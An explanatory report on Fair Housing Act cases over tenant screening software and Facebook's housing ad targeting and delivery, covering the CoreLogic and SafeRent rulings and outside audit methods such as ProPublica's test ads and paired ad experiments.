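# What Tenant Screening and Housing Ad Litigation Reveals About Auditing Deployed Models

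## How fair housing law came to apply to algorithms

The Fair Housing Act (FHA) is the 1968 United States law that prohibits housing discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex, disability, familial status or national origin. Congress wrote it with landlords, sellers, brokers and newspapers in mind. Since 2016, journalists, researchers, civil rights groups and federal agencies have used it to challenge two kinds of software: the advertising systems that determine which social media users see an apartment ad, and the tenant screening products that landlords use to check rental applicants.

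Outsiders tested tenant screening and housing ad models, lawyers obtained evidence about them in court, one company accepted a numerical target under a judge's supervision, and independent researchers later checked what the target had changed. People who want to oversee frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, have few other histories this complete to learn from.

### What the Act forbids

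Most of the litigation rests on two passages of 42 U.S.C. § 3604, *Discrimination in the sale or rental of housing and other prohibited practices*. Section 3604(a) makes it unlawful to refuse to sell or rent a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" one, because of a person's race, color, religion, sex, familial status or national origin. (Familial status covers people who have children under 18 at home or are pregnant.) Congress added sex in 1974 and familial status in 1988, when it also put a parallel ban on disability discrimination into section 3604(f). The words "make unavailable" extend the law well beyond landlords who refuse tenants. For example, a town can make housing unavailable by zoning out apartment buildings, even though it rents no homes itself.

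Section 3604(c) prohibits making, printing or publishing a housing ad that indicates a preference or limitation based on a protected characteristic, or causing someone else to do so. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which enforces the Act, applies the ban to where an ad runs as well as to its wording. Its regulations forbid choosing media or locations for an ad in a way that denies part of the market information about housing because of a protected characteristic. For example, a landlord might break this rule by advertising only in a newspaper that one ethnic group reads. HUD invoked the same regulation in its 2019 *Charge of Discrimination* against Facebook.

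Neither passage mentions computers or lists the businesses it binds. The FHA does not list income as a protected characteristic, so under the Act a landlord may turn people away for being poor. It also does not list people who pay with a housing voucher, a public subsidy that covers part of a low-income tenant's rent and goes directly to the landlord. A voucher holder who wants to sue under the Act has to connect the refusal to race, disability or another listed characteristic.

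A fair housing claim can allege disparate treatment or disparate impact. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, as when a landlord falsely tells Black callers that a flat is taken. Disparate impact means that a practice neutral on its face disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. Disparate impact claims don't require proof of intent, which is much of their appeal to people suing over software, because a model has no motives and its developer may never have thought about race.

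### One rental rule, three steps

HUD wrote a test for disparate impact claims into its regulations in 2013, and restored it in 2023 after a federal court had blocked a 2020 replacement. The federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont set out the same test in the Second Circuit's *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* (2026):

1. The plaintiff proves that the practice "caused or predictably will cause a discriminatory effect."
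2. The defendant proves that the practice is necessary to achieve "one or more substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interests."
3. The plaintiff can still win by proving that another practice, with a less discriminatory effect, could serve those interests.

HUD has since proposed deleting the regulation, and the proposal was still open in August (HUD, 2026). Lehman (2026) explains in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* that plaintiffs could still bring disparate impact claims in court if the regulation were deleted.

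A landlord might refuse anyone whom a previous landlord has tried to evict in the past seven years, even if the tenant won the case. In an invented example with 500 Black and 500 white applicants, this rule excludes 100 of the Black applicants (20%) and 40 of the white applicants (8%), a gap of 12 percentage points.

The landlord may still be able to rebut this apparently strong evidence. Perhaps the building also requires an income of three times the rent, and 65 of those 100 Black applicants and 8 of those 40 white applicants would have failed that requirement anyway. The eviction rule alone would then exclude 35 Black applicants (7%) and 32 white applicants (6.4%). Because nearly all of the gap disappears, the plaintiff would have sued over the wrong rule.

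If the overlap is small and the gap holds up, the landlord has to prove that the rule is needed. Rent records might prove this if they show that tenants with past eviction filings miss payments more often than others. The plaintiff then looks for a milder rule. Counting only cases from the past three years that the tenant lost might exclude 30 Black applicants (6%) and 15 white ones (3%). If the landlord would collect rent about as reliably under that rule, the original is unlawful, even though nobody intended harm. If missed payments would rise steeply, the landlord can probably keep the original rule.

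All of this is harder when a statistical model replaces the eviction rule. A rejected applicant cannot see which of the model's inputs led to the rejection, so even naming the practice is hard. The milder alternative may be a retrained version of the model, and usually only the developer, the company that builds and supplies the model, can make one and measure how well it works.

### Inclusive Communities and the demand for a cause

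For decades, disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act rested on lower-court rulings. The Supreme Court recognized such claims by five votes to four in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project, Inc.* (2015), a dispute over subsidies that did not involve software.

Texas distributes federal tax credits to developers of low-income housing. The Inclusive Communities Project, a nonprofit that helps low-income families find homes, argued that the state gave too many credits to projects in mostly Black parts of inner-city Dallas and too few to projects in mostly white suburbs. It relied on statistics showing that the state had approved credits for 49.7% of proposed units in areas that were less than 10% white, compared with 37.4% in areas that were at least 90% white. In the city of Dallas, 92.29% of the subsidized units were in census tracts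 where less than half of residents were white. The trial court ruled for the nonprofit because the state had not proved that no less discriminatory method existed. An appeals court reversed because HUD's new regulation required the plaintiff to prove that one did.

The Supreme Court addressed a more basic question, whether the Act allows disparate impact claims at all, and Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion held that it does. Kennedy reasoned that the words "make unavailable" are about what a practice does to people looking for homes, whatever its author meant to do, and that the Court had already read similar wording in employment law that way. He also noted that by 1988 all nine appeals courts to consider the question had accepted disparate impact claims, and that when Congress amended the Act that year, it added exemptions that would have been pointless if the Act did not allow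 those claims. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, arguing that the employment precedent was wrong because acting "because of" race means having race as one's reason, which requires intent.

Kennedy allowed disparate-impact claims but limited them. A plaintiff must show that a policy of the defendant's causes the statistical disparity, which he called a "robust causality requirement." He gave two reasons for it. First, defendants should not be liable for disparities they did not create. Second, an agency or landlord that faced liability for every racial imbalance would adopt racial quotas, which would raise constitutional problems of their own. The Texas case illustrated the risk, since a housing authority might be sued whether it built in the inner city or in the suburbs. The Court wanted the law to target "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers," a phrase from the employment cases,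 and it wanted judges to reject weak claims early.

Kennedy had the same worry about remedies. He wrote that courts that find a violation should concentrate on ending the offending practice, by race-neutral means where they can, because orders that impose racial targets "might raise more difficult constitutional questions." That caution is relevant to any remedy that scores an algorithm's output by race.

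Software makes the causation requirement easier to meet in one way and harder in another. Kennedy doubted that a single decision about where to build would count as a policy, but a screening rule that runs unchanged on every applicant plainly looks like one, and so does a delivery algorithm that handles every ad. However, several companies often stand between the code and the lost apartment, and each can blame the next. Courts have differed over how much proof to require. According to Justia's summary of *Inclusive Communities Project, Inc. v. Lincoln Property Co.* (2019), one appeals court read Kennedy's language as stricter than HUD's regulation.

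### How a housing ad finds its audience

The fullest public accounts of how a housing ad system works concern Facebook, the company renamed Meta in 2021. They come from two sets of government accusations, HUD's 2019 charge and the U.S. Department of Justice's complaint in *United States of America v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2022). The case settled before a trial could test the discrimination allegations. The agencies' descriptions of the ad tools are better supported, since much of what they describe is menus that any advertiser could open, and HUD quoted Facebook's own marketing and help pages.

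An advertiser first chooses who may see an ad, which is called ad targeting. According to HUD, Facebook gave advertisers a toggle to exclude men or women, a map on which they could draw a red line around areas to leave out, and hundreds of thousands of attributes they could use to include or exclude people, such as "moms of grade school kids," "Hijab Fashion" and "Childfree." Until at least 2019, housing advertisers could also select people by what Facebook called "multicultural affinity," with categories such as African American and Hispanic. Everyone who fits the advertiser's choices is in the eligible audience.

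The advertiser can also ask the platform to find more people like its existing customers, using a tool Facebook called Lookalike Audiences. The advertiser supplies a list of people, called the source audience, and a machine-learning algorithm looks for other users who share their traits. Facebook alone decides which users are similar enough. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that the tool used users' sex and religion to select audiences for housing ads until at least 2019. That year Facebook restricted the algorithm's data and renamed the housing version Special Ad Audience, but the department alleged that sex still affected the results. A landlord whose present tenants are mostly white may get a mostly white lookalike audience without asking for one.

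In the next step, ad delivery, the platform automatically chooses which eligible users see the ad. Each time a space opens in a user's feed, the ads for which that user is eligible compete in an auction. The outcome depends on each advertiser's bid and the platform's prediction of how likely the user is to click on the ad or otherwise engage with it. The people who see the ad, its actual audience, can differ a good deal from the eligible audience. HUD alleged that some housing ads reached tens of thousands of people who were nearly all men or nearly all women.

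An ad system can favor some protected groups over others without anyone intending it. HUD argued that because the pages users "like" vary sharply by protected group, an algorithm that sorts people by their likes will roughly reproduce those groups. Prices can also skew who sees an ad. A 2016 Facebook help page, which HUD quoted, explained that if there were "more and cheaper opportunities among men than women," the system would automatically spend more of the budget on men. Women may cost more to reach because shops and cosmetics brands are bidding for them, in which case a housing ad is shown more to men for reasons unrelated to housing. Advertisers can't easily correct the skew. HUD alleged that even when an advertiser deliberately targeted an underrepresented group, the system still tended to withhold the ad from people it rated unlikely to respond.

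An advertiser who ticks a box to exclude mothers faces a familiar claim of disparate treatment. The claim is less clear when the platform's algorithms decide who sees an ad. The Justice Department pleaded both disparate treatment and disparate impact, alleging that the algorithms used protected characteristics as inputs and that, whatever the inputs, they steered certain housing ads away from users by race.

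### From court records to a lease decision

Tenant screening has a simpler structure than housing advertising, and fewer of the people involved are unaware of it. The deployer, a landlord or property manager, enters an applicant's details and gets back a screening report. The Second Circuit described one such product, CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions' CrimSAFE, in detail.

The screening tool first searches CoreLogic's database, which holds criminal records from more than 800 jurisdictions, sorted into crimes against property, persons and society and then into finer classes. Any such search has to match records to people, and a shared name or a mistyped birth date can attach a stranger's record to an applicant.

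CrimSAFE then filters the records it has found by type of offense, severity, age, and whether they ended in a conviction or only a charge. The landlord controls these settings and can choose a lookback period of zero to 99 years for convictions and zero to seven years for charges. One landlord can therefore ignore everything but recent violent felonies, while another can exclude people for life over a minor conviction, or for years over a charge that never led to a conviction.

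Scoring condenses an applicant's file into a number. A credit score is the common example, and some screening companies sell their own scores for rental applicants. Landlords set the criteria for a filter, but a score's developer usually picks the inputs and their weights, and the landlord may know little beyond the result and a cutoff.

The last stage is a recommendation, which appears in CrimSAFE's report as a "lease decision" and combines the landlord's criteria with the applicant's credit score and criminal history. The landlord can overrule it, but also chooses how much its staff see. An on-site manager may see only the words "Record(s) Found," which leaves very little to weigh. If the landlord decides to refuse the applicant, the software can draft the letter.

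### The main cases

Housing groups sued Facebook in March 2018, and the company settled a group of lawsuits the week before HUD brought its charge, ProPublica reported. The ACLU (2019), a party to the settlement, expected it to address many of the targeting practices in HUD's charge. Facebook chose to answer that charge in federal court, which led to a suit by the U.S. Department of Justice. *United States Attorney Resolves Groundbreaking Suit Against Meta Platforms, Inc* called it the department's first case on algorithmic bias under the FHA. The department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, gives the dates of the suit and its settlement.

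| Case | Dates | System at issue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil rights groups' complaints against Facebook | March 2018 to March 2019 | Ad targeting | Settlement; new limits on housing ads from September 2019 |
| HUD charge against Facebook | March 28, 2019 | Ad targeting, lookalike audiences, ad delivery | Moved to federal court as *United States v. Meta* |
| *United States v. Meta* | Filed June 21, 2022; settlement approved June 27, 2022 | Ad targeting, lookalike audiences, ad delivery | Settlement, with a new system for housing ad delivery |
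| *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic* | Filed April 24, 2018; appeal decided February 20, 2026 | CrimSAFE criminal record screening | CoreLogic not liable under the FHA |
| *Louis v. SafeRent* | 2022 to 2024 | Scores for rental applicants, including voucher holders | Settlement |

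## Who answers for the outcome, the developer or the user

When a building's Hispanic applicants are rejected more often than its white applicants, an auditor has to decide whether to examine the landlord or the developer of the screening model. The evidence is in the landlord's settings and files if the landlord's rules produced the gap, but the developer has it if the model did. Correcting the model could also affect every other building that uses it. Courts face the same choice when a rejected applicant sues.

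In July 2023, two federal judges ruled differently in tenant screening cases involving the same company, CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, now called SafeRent Solutions. On July 20, a judge in Connecticut cleared the company of FHA liability over its CrimSAFE product. Six days later, a judge in Massachusetts let tenants proceed with an FHA suit over its SafeRent Score.

### A filter and a score

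CrimSAFE runs on a grid that the landlord fills in. Connecticut judge Vanessa Bryant (2023) described the grid in *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC*. It has 36 rows, one for each type of offense, and four columns, for felony convictions, felony charges, other convictions and other charges. The landlord enters a lookback period in each cell, or a zero to turn the alert off.

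CoreLogic also sells a cheaper product, CrimCHECK, that reports every matching record. Over the same period and applicant pool, CrimCHECK reported records for 14% of applicants and CrimSAFE for 6%. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions (2024) argued in its appeal brief that the filter therefore helps applicants get housing. It does if the landlord would otherwise have rejected people over the unfiltered list, but if the landlord would otherwise have run no criminal check, the 6% are worse off.

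The landlord can only choose among categories that CoreLogic wrote. Bryant pointed out a flaw in those categories in 2020, according to the *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, which the U.S. Department of Justice filed as an outside party to the appeal. CoreLogic had put some traffic accidents in the same category as vandalism, while conceding that such accidents have nothing to do with being a good tenant. A landlord therefore could not screen out applicants for vandalism without also screening out some for traffic accidents.

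The SafeRent Score leaves the landlord far less to set, according to the tenants who sued. The Massachusetts judge, Angel Kelley (2023), summarized their allegations in *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*. An algorithm combines an applicant's credit history, bankruptcies, overdue accounts, payment record and eviction history into a number between 200 and 800, meant to predict how well the person will keep to a lease. The landlord picks a minimum score, and SafeRent returns a decision to accept, decline or accept with conditions. SafeRent doesn't disclose the weights, and landlords can't change them. The score also leaves out housing vouchers, although a voucher guarantees the landlord part of the rent. SafeRent settled in 2024, so no trial tested these allegations.

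| Choice | CrimSAFE | SafeRent Score, as alleged |
|---|---|---|
| What counts against an applicant | Landlord, within CoreLogic's categories | SafeRent |
| How much each item counts | No weighting; one matching record triggers an alert | SafeRent, in secret |
| Where the line falls | Landlord sets the years to look back | Landlord sets the minimum score |
| What the report tells staff | Landlord can edit the wording and hide the records | A score and an accept, decline or conditional decision |
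| Whether to rent | Landlord | Landlord formally; SafeRent in effect |

### How Mikhail Arroyo lost an apartment

In July 2015 an accident injured Mikhail Arroyo's brain and left him unable to walk or talk. By the following April he was ready to leave his nursing home, and his mother, Carmen, wanted to care for him. She lived in a one-bedroom apartment at ArtSpace Windham, a Connecticut complex run by WinnResidential, and asked to move into a two-bedroom apartment with him. WinnResidential, which manages more than 120,000 homes nationwide, required a background check on him.

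On April 26, 2016, the on-site manager typed Mikhail's details into CrimSAFE. The credit result was "accept with conditions." The criminal result was "Record(s) Found," followed by an instruction to verify the records and apply the building's own policies. The manager couldn't verify them because WinnResidential had hidden the records from its on-site staff. An executive later explained that commissions might sway leasing agents and that the company wanted someone more senior to make these decisions. The manager told Carmen Arroyo that Mikhail's application had failed and gave her CoreLogic's phone number on a sticky note.

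She did not learn the reason until December, partly because CoreLogic would not give her his file. The record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania from before the accident. She sent the Pennsylvania court his medical history, and in April 2017 it told her that the charge had been withdrawn. With help from the Connecticut Fair Housing Center, a nonprofit, she had also filed a complaint against WinnResidential with the state's human rights commission. WinnResidential let Mikhail move in that June, ten days after a hearing and almost 14 months after turning him down. It later paid $50,000 to settle the complaint and agreed to train its staff.

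Both companies had recently been warned about records like his. On April 4, 2016, HUD published guidance saying that a landlord cannot justify excluding people over arrests that did not lead to convictions. CoreLogic emailed its customers about the guidance on April 15 and reminded them that they were responsible for setting the criteria. A WinnResidential vice president replied the next day that she would discuss it with the company's lawyers. Ten days later, WinnResidential's settings still flagged a charge without a conviction.

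In its answer to the state complaint, WinnResidential said that it did not know the facts behind the criminal findings. It said it had hired a vendor to run the checks and that its staff "trust in the results they are given." Bryant found that the regional manager who signed this answer had contradicted it in testimony, saying that WinnResidential could get the details. Its executives could open the full records, even if the on-site manager could not. If WinnResidential had lacked that access, CoreLogic would have looked much more like the real decision-maker.

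### From a triable case to a verdict for CoreLogic

Carmen Arroyo and the Connecticut Fair Housing Center sued CoreLogic in April 2018. They argued that CrimSAFE had a disparate impact on Hispanic and Black applicants, and they sought damages, including the cost of Mikhail's extra year in a nursing home.

Bryant twice refused to end the case early. In 2019 she ruled that nothing in the FHA shielded a screening company. In 2020 she found that a reasonable judge or jury could hold CoreLogic responsible, because it had grouped unlike offenses together and let landlords disqualify people who had never been convicted. She then heard ten days of evidence without a jury between March and November 2022, and ruled for CoreLogic.

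In 2020 it was unclear whether landlords could see the records behind an alert. Evidence at trial showed that every new user could see them by default, and that a landlord had to untick a box to hide them. Bryant concluded that the landlord controlled who saw the reports, which records mattered, how staff reviewed them and whom to accept, and that CoreLogic's connection to the outcome was "tenuous."

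Some evidence pointed the other way. In an August 2015 sales proposal, CoreLogic promised to relieve staff of interpreting criminal records and to deliver "an accept/decline leasing decision." On the configuration screen, landlords entered how many years they wanted to "decline" people for each crime. At a 2019 review meeting, CoreLogic suggested in a written summary that WinnResidential could "possibly increase" its settings if it had trouble with a "criminal element." Bryant gave little weight to the word "decline," reasoning that much of the material using it was old and newer reports used neutral wording.

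This is the weakest part of Bryant's ruling. The proposal was only eight months old when WinnResidential rejected Mikhail, and the detailed part of his report included the words "disqualifying records were found." The on-site manager evidently took the result as a rejection. Bryant's reasoning about the settings was stronger. WinnResidential chose them, could change them without asking CoreLogic, and could accept any applicant the software flagged. When landlords asked, CoreLogic's account managers told them what other customers had chosen, but also told them that the choice was up to the landlord.

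### The appeal and the "first step"

On February 20, 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the result but corrected Bryant's reasoning. She had first asked whether the FHA applied to CoreLogic, then turned to the three-step disparate impact test. The appeals court held that there is no such preliminary step, because the Act does not exclude any class of defendant. Courts had already applied it to banks, insurers and real estate agents.

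The court also saw a sign that Congress expected the Act to apply to criminal record screening in one of the 1988 exemptions, which covers landlords who reject people convicted of making or distributing illegal drugs. A screening company can therefore be liable if the plaintiff proves the usual elements.

Causation is one of those elements and belongs to the first step of the test. The plaintiff must show that the defendant's practice was the proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause close enough for the law to assign responsibility. The court took its standard from *Bank of America v. City of Miami*, a 2017 Supreme Court case that requires a "direct relation" between the conduct and the injury. Liability generally extends no further than the first link in the causal chain after the defendant's conduct.

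CoreLogic supplied CrimSAFE, a tool for finding and filtering records. WinnResidential decided which records to look for, which employees could read them, what message would accompany an alert, whether to investigate or send a rejection letter, and whether to rent to the applicant. The court concluded that these decisions led to Mikhail's rejection. It added that CrimSAFE had found a record for Mikhail only because WinnResidential had set it to look for records of that kind.

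Arroyo argued that CoreLogic had made housing harder to get and could foresee the consequences. The court replied that many actions make housing harder to get, and that foreseeing a harm is different from directly causing it. This reading is demanding, because HUD's regulation could be read to require only that a practice "predictably will cause" a discriminatory effect. Under the court's approach, a developer can know that some customers will use a setting unlawfully, keep offering it, and still not be the proximate cause of what they do.

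She also argued that CoreLogic could have prevented the harm by removing old records and charges without convictions from what landlords could search. The court answered that federal credit reporting law lets CoreLogic report charges less than seven years old, and that giving a landlord lawful information does not by itself violate the FHA. Holding CoreLogic liable for not withholding that information would extend liability well past the first step in the causal chain.

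Her last argument relied on the "cat's paw" theory, which in employment law covers a biased supervisor who gets someone else to do the firing. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), a vice president fired an employee after believing a supervisor's false complaints about him. The Supreme Court held that the employer could be liable for the supervisor's bias. The Second Circuit limited the theory to cases where the final decision-maker is a "mere conduit" for someone else. WinnResidential was applying its own policies to accurate information, so it was not a conduit for CoreLogic. Even if those policies were unlawful, they "did not originate with CoreLogic."

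Much of the decision's protection for developers depends on what Bryant found about this product and this landlord, because the Second Circuit treats proximate cause as a factual finding and overturns it only for clear error. A plaintiff with evidence that landlords could not use the controls, or did not know about them, would have a different case. The rule about the first step is harder for plaintiffs to get around, because a landlord nearly always makes some decision after the software has run.

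### The SafeRent tenants

Mary Louis, a Black woman whose voucher covered about 69% of her rent, applied for an apartment at Granada Highlands in Massachusetts. The manager, Metropolitan Management Group, wrote that its screening service had "denied" her tenancy because her SafeRent Score was too low. When she offered references from landlords and employers, Metropolitan replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result. She rented an apartment that cost $200 a month more, in an area with more crime.

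SafeRent asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it is not a landlord and makes no housing decisions. Kelley refused. At this stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, and she held that they plausibly showed SafeRent had real authority over the outcome. The plaintiff alleged that SafeRent alone decided how to calculate the scores, that it sold the product as a way to "automate human judgment," and that landlords relied on the answer without knowing how SafeRent had reached it.

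SafeRent and Metropolitan also argued that the tenants had not shown which part of the score caused any racial gap. The tenants cited median credit scores of 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers, and alleged that the SafeRent Score depended heavily on credit history. Kelley found it reasonable to infer that such a score would exclude more Black and Hispanic applicants. She did not fault the tenants for failing to specify the weights, which SafeRent kept secret. She dismissed only their claims under a state consumer protection law.

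Another part of the complaint suggests that the score did not always decide the outcome. A different landlord rejected a second plaintiff, Monica Douglas, after SafeRent's screening, but she appealed with an advocacy group's help and got the apartment. That landlord, at least, could overrule the result. Metropolitan may have been unable to do so, or it may have had a policy of never doing it. The court would have had to determine which at trial, just as Bryant had to determine whether WinnResidential could see the records it claimed not to know about.

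### Whether the rulings conflict

The two outcomes are compatible. Kelley distinguished the Connecticut trial in a footnote because it came after discovery, when each side can compel the other to produce evidence, and because it concerned a different product. Bryant herself had let the CoreLogic case proceed at the same early stage. The products also divide choices between developer and landlord differently enough to justify different results. With CrimSAFE, the landlord wrote the rule that excluded Mikhail, while Metropolitan chose a cutoff on a scale whose meaning it did not know.

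The reasoning is harder to reconcile, because Kelley dismissed the point that landlords make the final decision, while the Second Circuit treated it as close to decisive. She also quoted, with approval, Bryant's 2019 statement that screening companies should not be able to let customers set unlawful standards "with impunity." That idea has little force in the Second Circuit after the 2026 ruling, but federal courts in Massachusetts don't have to follow that ruling because they belong to the First Circuit.

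If a score like SafeRent's came before the Second Circuit, the developer would argue that the landlord sets the minimum score and makes the final decision, both after the developer's conduct. The tenant would answer that the disputed policy is the score's weighting, which comes from the developer, and that a landlord who treats the score as final is the conduit that was missing in CoreLogic. The tenant seems to have the stronger argument but could still lose, because the cat's paw cases involve people with biased motives, which a disparate impact claim doesn't require.

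The federal government supported the tenants in both cases. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2023), filed in the SafeRent case, argued that the FHA prohibits acts regardless of who commits them, and that a screening company is directly liable for its own conduct. The Second Circuit later agreed that the Act excludes no class of defendant. It did not accept the department's argument in the CoreLogic appeal that a company's lack of control over the final decision is relevant but not decisive.

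The department's main analogy was insurance. Lenders require borrowers to insure their homes, so an insurer that refuses to cover Black neighborhoods can make housing unavailable there, even though a lender could waive its requirement. Courts have held insurers liable on that basis. The comparison suits the SafeRent Score better than CrimSAFE, because an insurer decides for itself whom to cover, while CrimSAFE applied criteria that WinnResidential had picked. The department also described CrimSAFE as recommending "accept" or "decline," but Bryant had found that wording mostly in older materials, and it did not appear in Mikhail's criminal result.

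The department's most useful suggestion was that the trial court look at how often ArtSpace departed from CrimSAFE's results and how other landlords used the product. An auditor can measure both. Bryant's findings are mostly about what landlords could do with CrimSAFE, and much less about how often they did it. A landlord who overrules the software for one flagged applicant in three is exercising judgment, but one who could overrule it and never does has left the decision to whoever wrote the rule, who may be the landlord's own head office or the developer.

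### The incentive to hand over the controls

Together, these rulings give developers a reason to offer customers more settings. CoreLogic's defense relied on a configurable grid, full access by default, a cautious default message, training, and a contract that made the landlord solely responsible for obeying the law. Most of these are easy to provide. SafeRent faced a harder case because, according to the tenants, it had kept control of the important choices.

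Responsibility risks falling on the landlord, the party that knows least. CoreLogic designed the categories and dealt with landlords nationwide, while a single landlord sees only its own applicants. CoreLogic could also measure results for its customers. It told WinnResidential that 762 searches in 2018, or 2.2% of applicants, had turned up disqualifying records. Removing the option to flag charges without convictions would have changed the outcome at every building that used the option, but after the Second Circuit's ruling a plaintiff would struggle to make CoreLogic remove it.

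Handing control to landlords is not always an evasion, because a landlord who can read the record and change the rule can fix a mistake. Metropolitan told Louis it could not do this. Landlords also remain liable for how they use their settings, as WinnResidential's $50,000 payment suggests. But developers have a commercial reason to keep some control, since customers pay for software that saves them from making decisions. CoreLogic charged more for CrimSAFE than for the unfiltered list because CrimSAFE did more of the screening.

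### Ad platforms and Section 230

Advertising platforms have a further defense under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a landlord posts an ad that reads "no children," the website hosting it is generally immune, although a newspaper that printed the same ad could be liable under the FHA. The immunity does not cover content that the service helped create or develop.

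Much of the law on that exception comes from a housing case. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled on a roommate-matching website that required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to match them. The court held that the site was immune for what users typed into an open comment box, but not for the questions it wrote or for the matching, because there it had materially contributed to the alleged illegality. The site won on another ground in 2012, when the court decided that the FHA does not cover the choice of a roommate.

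*Vargas v. Facebook* applied the exception to ad targeting. Rosemarie Vargas, a disabled Hispanic woman with children, searched for housing on Facebook in New York alongside a white friend who used the same search criteria. She alleged that the friend saw more ads for housing in better locations. Their comparison was an informal paired test. The two trials in a paired test should differ in only one feature, but two people's accounts differ in many ways besides race. The trial court dismissed the suit in 2021, partly because it regarded Facebook's tools as neutral and the advertisers as responsible for how they used them.

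The Ninth Circuit revived the case in 2023. It reasoned that Facebook had created the categories, sorted its users into them and given housing advertisers the means to exclude people, so the claim concerned Facebook's own conduct. In the court's view, the tools were not neutral just because Facebook also offered them to other kinds of advertisers. The judges ruled only on whether the suit could proceed, and their decision is not binding precedent.

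A California appeals court reached a similar result the same year in *Liapes v. Facebook*. Samantha Liapes, who was 48, alleged that Facebook had kept life insurance ads from her because of her age and sex, in violation of California's civil rights law. She challenged both the menus Facebook offered to advertisers and its own delivery algorithm, which she said used age and sex to decide who saw an ad. The court held that Section 230 did not protect Facebook from these claims at that stage, and it reversed the trial court's dismissal.

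The Second Circuit took the settings in CoreLogic's CrimSAFE as evidence that the landlord was in charge, while the Ninth Circuit took Facebook's categories as evidence of the platform's own contribution. The first ruling concerned causation and the second immunity, and a platform that loses its immunity can still argue that the advertiser caused the harm. The menus also offered different choices. CrimSAFE listed types of crime, whereas Facebook let advertisers select people by sex and by whether they had children.

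Ad delivery gives a platform much less room to blame its customer, who did not choose the skew and may never learn of it.

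## Testing an ad platform from the outside

Journalists and researchers could not inspect Facebook's ad system, but they could open ordinary advertiser accounts and buy ads. This was enough for a black-box audit, a test that uses only a system's inputs and outputs. The testers chose the ads and the audiences. Facebook approved or rejected each ad and, once it ran, reported who had seen it. Discriminatory targeting was easy to expose this way, but delivery was much harder to test because the results of a single ad show very little about how Facebook delivers ads.

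### Ads that Facebook should have refused

In October 2016, ProPublica bought an ad in Facebook's housing categories. It aimed the ad at people looking for a home and excluded anyone with an "affinity" for African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic people. Facebook approved the ad within 15 minutes. ProPublica later clarified that the ad did not itself offer housing, which made it weaker evidence of an FHA violation than a real listing would have been.

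Facebook replied that its policies already prohibited advertisers from using its targeting options to discriminate. It also defended the categories, saying that an "ethnic affinity" was not a race because Facebook inferred it from the pages and posts people engaged with, and that an advertiser might exclude the Hispanic group from an English-language campaign to compare that campaign with a Spanish one. About two weeks later, Facebook promised to stop advertisers from using ethnicity to filter housing, job and credit ads, according to *Facebook tweaks race-based ad targeting policy* (2016). In February 2017 it announced an automated system to enforce the promise.

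ProPublica tested the promise that November. It reused its 2016 targeting for an ad offering a fictional New York apartment, then bought dozens more ads that excluded groups such as Jews, Spanish speakers, mothers of high school students and people interested in wheelchair ramps. ProPublica reported that Facebook approved every ad within three minutes except one that excluded people interested in Islam, which it approved in 22. Another ad targeted only Brooklyn ZIP codes where most residents were non-Hispanic white, and Facebook's ad portal displayed a message saying the buyers' "audience selection is great!"

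Facebook called this a failure in its enforcement and blamed a technical fault. It added that the system had successfully flagged millions of other ads. That may well be true, but ProPublica could not have checked it, because a buyer sees only what happens to its own ads. Facebook had promised to refuse housing ads that excluded people by race, so a single approval was enough to show a broken promise, without measuring how often the system worked. Dozens of approvals in a row also made it implausible that the test had caught a rare error.

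The next round of tests showed that Facebook had only partly fixed the problem. By the time fair housing groups sued in 2018, Facebook no longer let advertisers exclude people by race, and it had rejected a housing ad that ProPublica aimed specifically at African Americans. But ProPublica and the housing groups could still exclude people interested in Telemundo, a Spanish-language television network.

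### Why delivery needs a comparison

All of these tests could stop once Facebook approved the ad, because the targeting options were the evidence. Testing delivery requires running the ad, and the results are ambiguous. Suppose an apartment ad with no exclusions reaches an audience that is 60% women. Perhaps more women were online that day, or rival advertisers had bid up the price of reaching men, or Facebook's software predicted that women were more likely to click. The advertiser's report shows the same 60% in each case, and it gives no figures for race.

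When HUD charged Facebook in March 2019, the company responded that the agency had "no evidence" that its delivery system created discrimination. Evidence appeared within days in *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019). The researchers had spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads, which people saw millions of times. In each paired test, they ran two or more ads at the same time, with the same target audience and budget, and varied only the content and the page the ads linked to. The number of women online and the bids of rival advertisers should affect all the ads in a test equally, so if the ads still reach different audiences, the difference must come from how the platform handled their content.

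The method has five steps when the question is about race:

1. **Build a neutral audience.** North Carolina publishes a voter file that includes each voter's name, address and race. The researchers uploaded lists with equal numbers of Black and white voters, and Facebook matched the names to its users.
2. **Tie race to location.** Facebook reported where people saw an ad, using television market regions called Designated Market Areas (DMAs). One list held 400,000 white voters from around Raleigh–Durham and Wilmington and 400,000 Black voters from Charlotte, Greensboro and two other areas. The researchers could therefore count a viewer in Raleigh as white and a viewer in Charlotte as Black.
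3. **Swap the regions.** A second list held Black voters from Raleigh–Durham and Wilmington and white voters from the other areas.
4. **Run the ads together.** Every ad had the same budget, bidding strategy and start time.
5. **Compare the audiences.** The researchers looked for differences between the ads, whatever the racial mix of any one of them.

The swap controls for local tastes. If people around Charlotte like luxury rentals, whatever their race, an ad for a luxury rental will seem to favor Black users on the first list and white users on the second. Running the ad on both lists cancels the effect.

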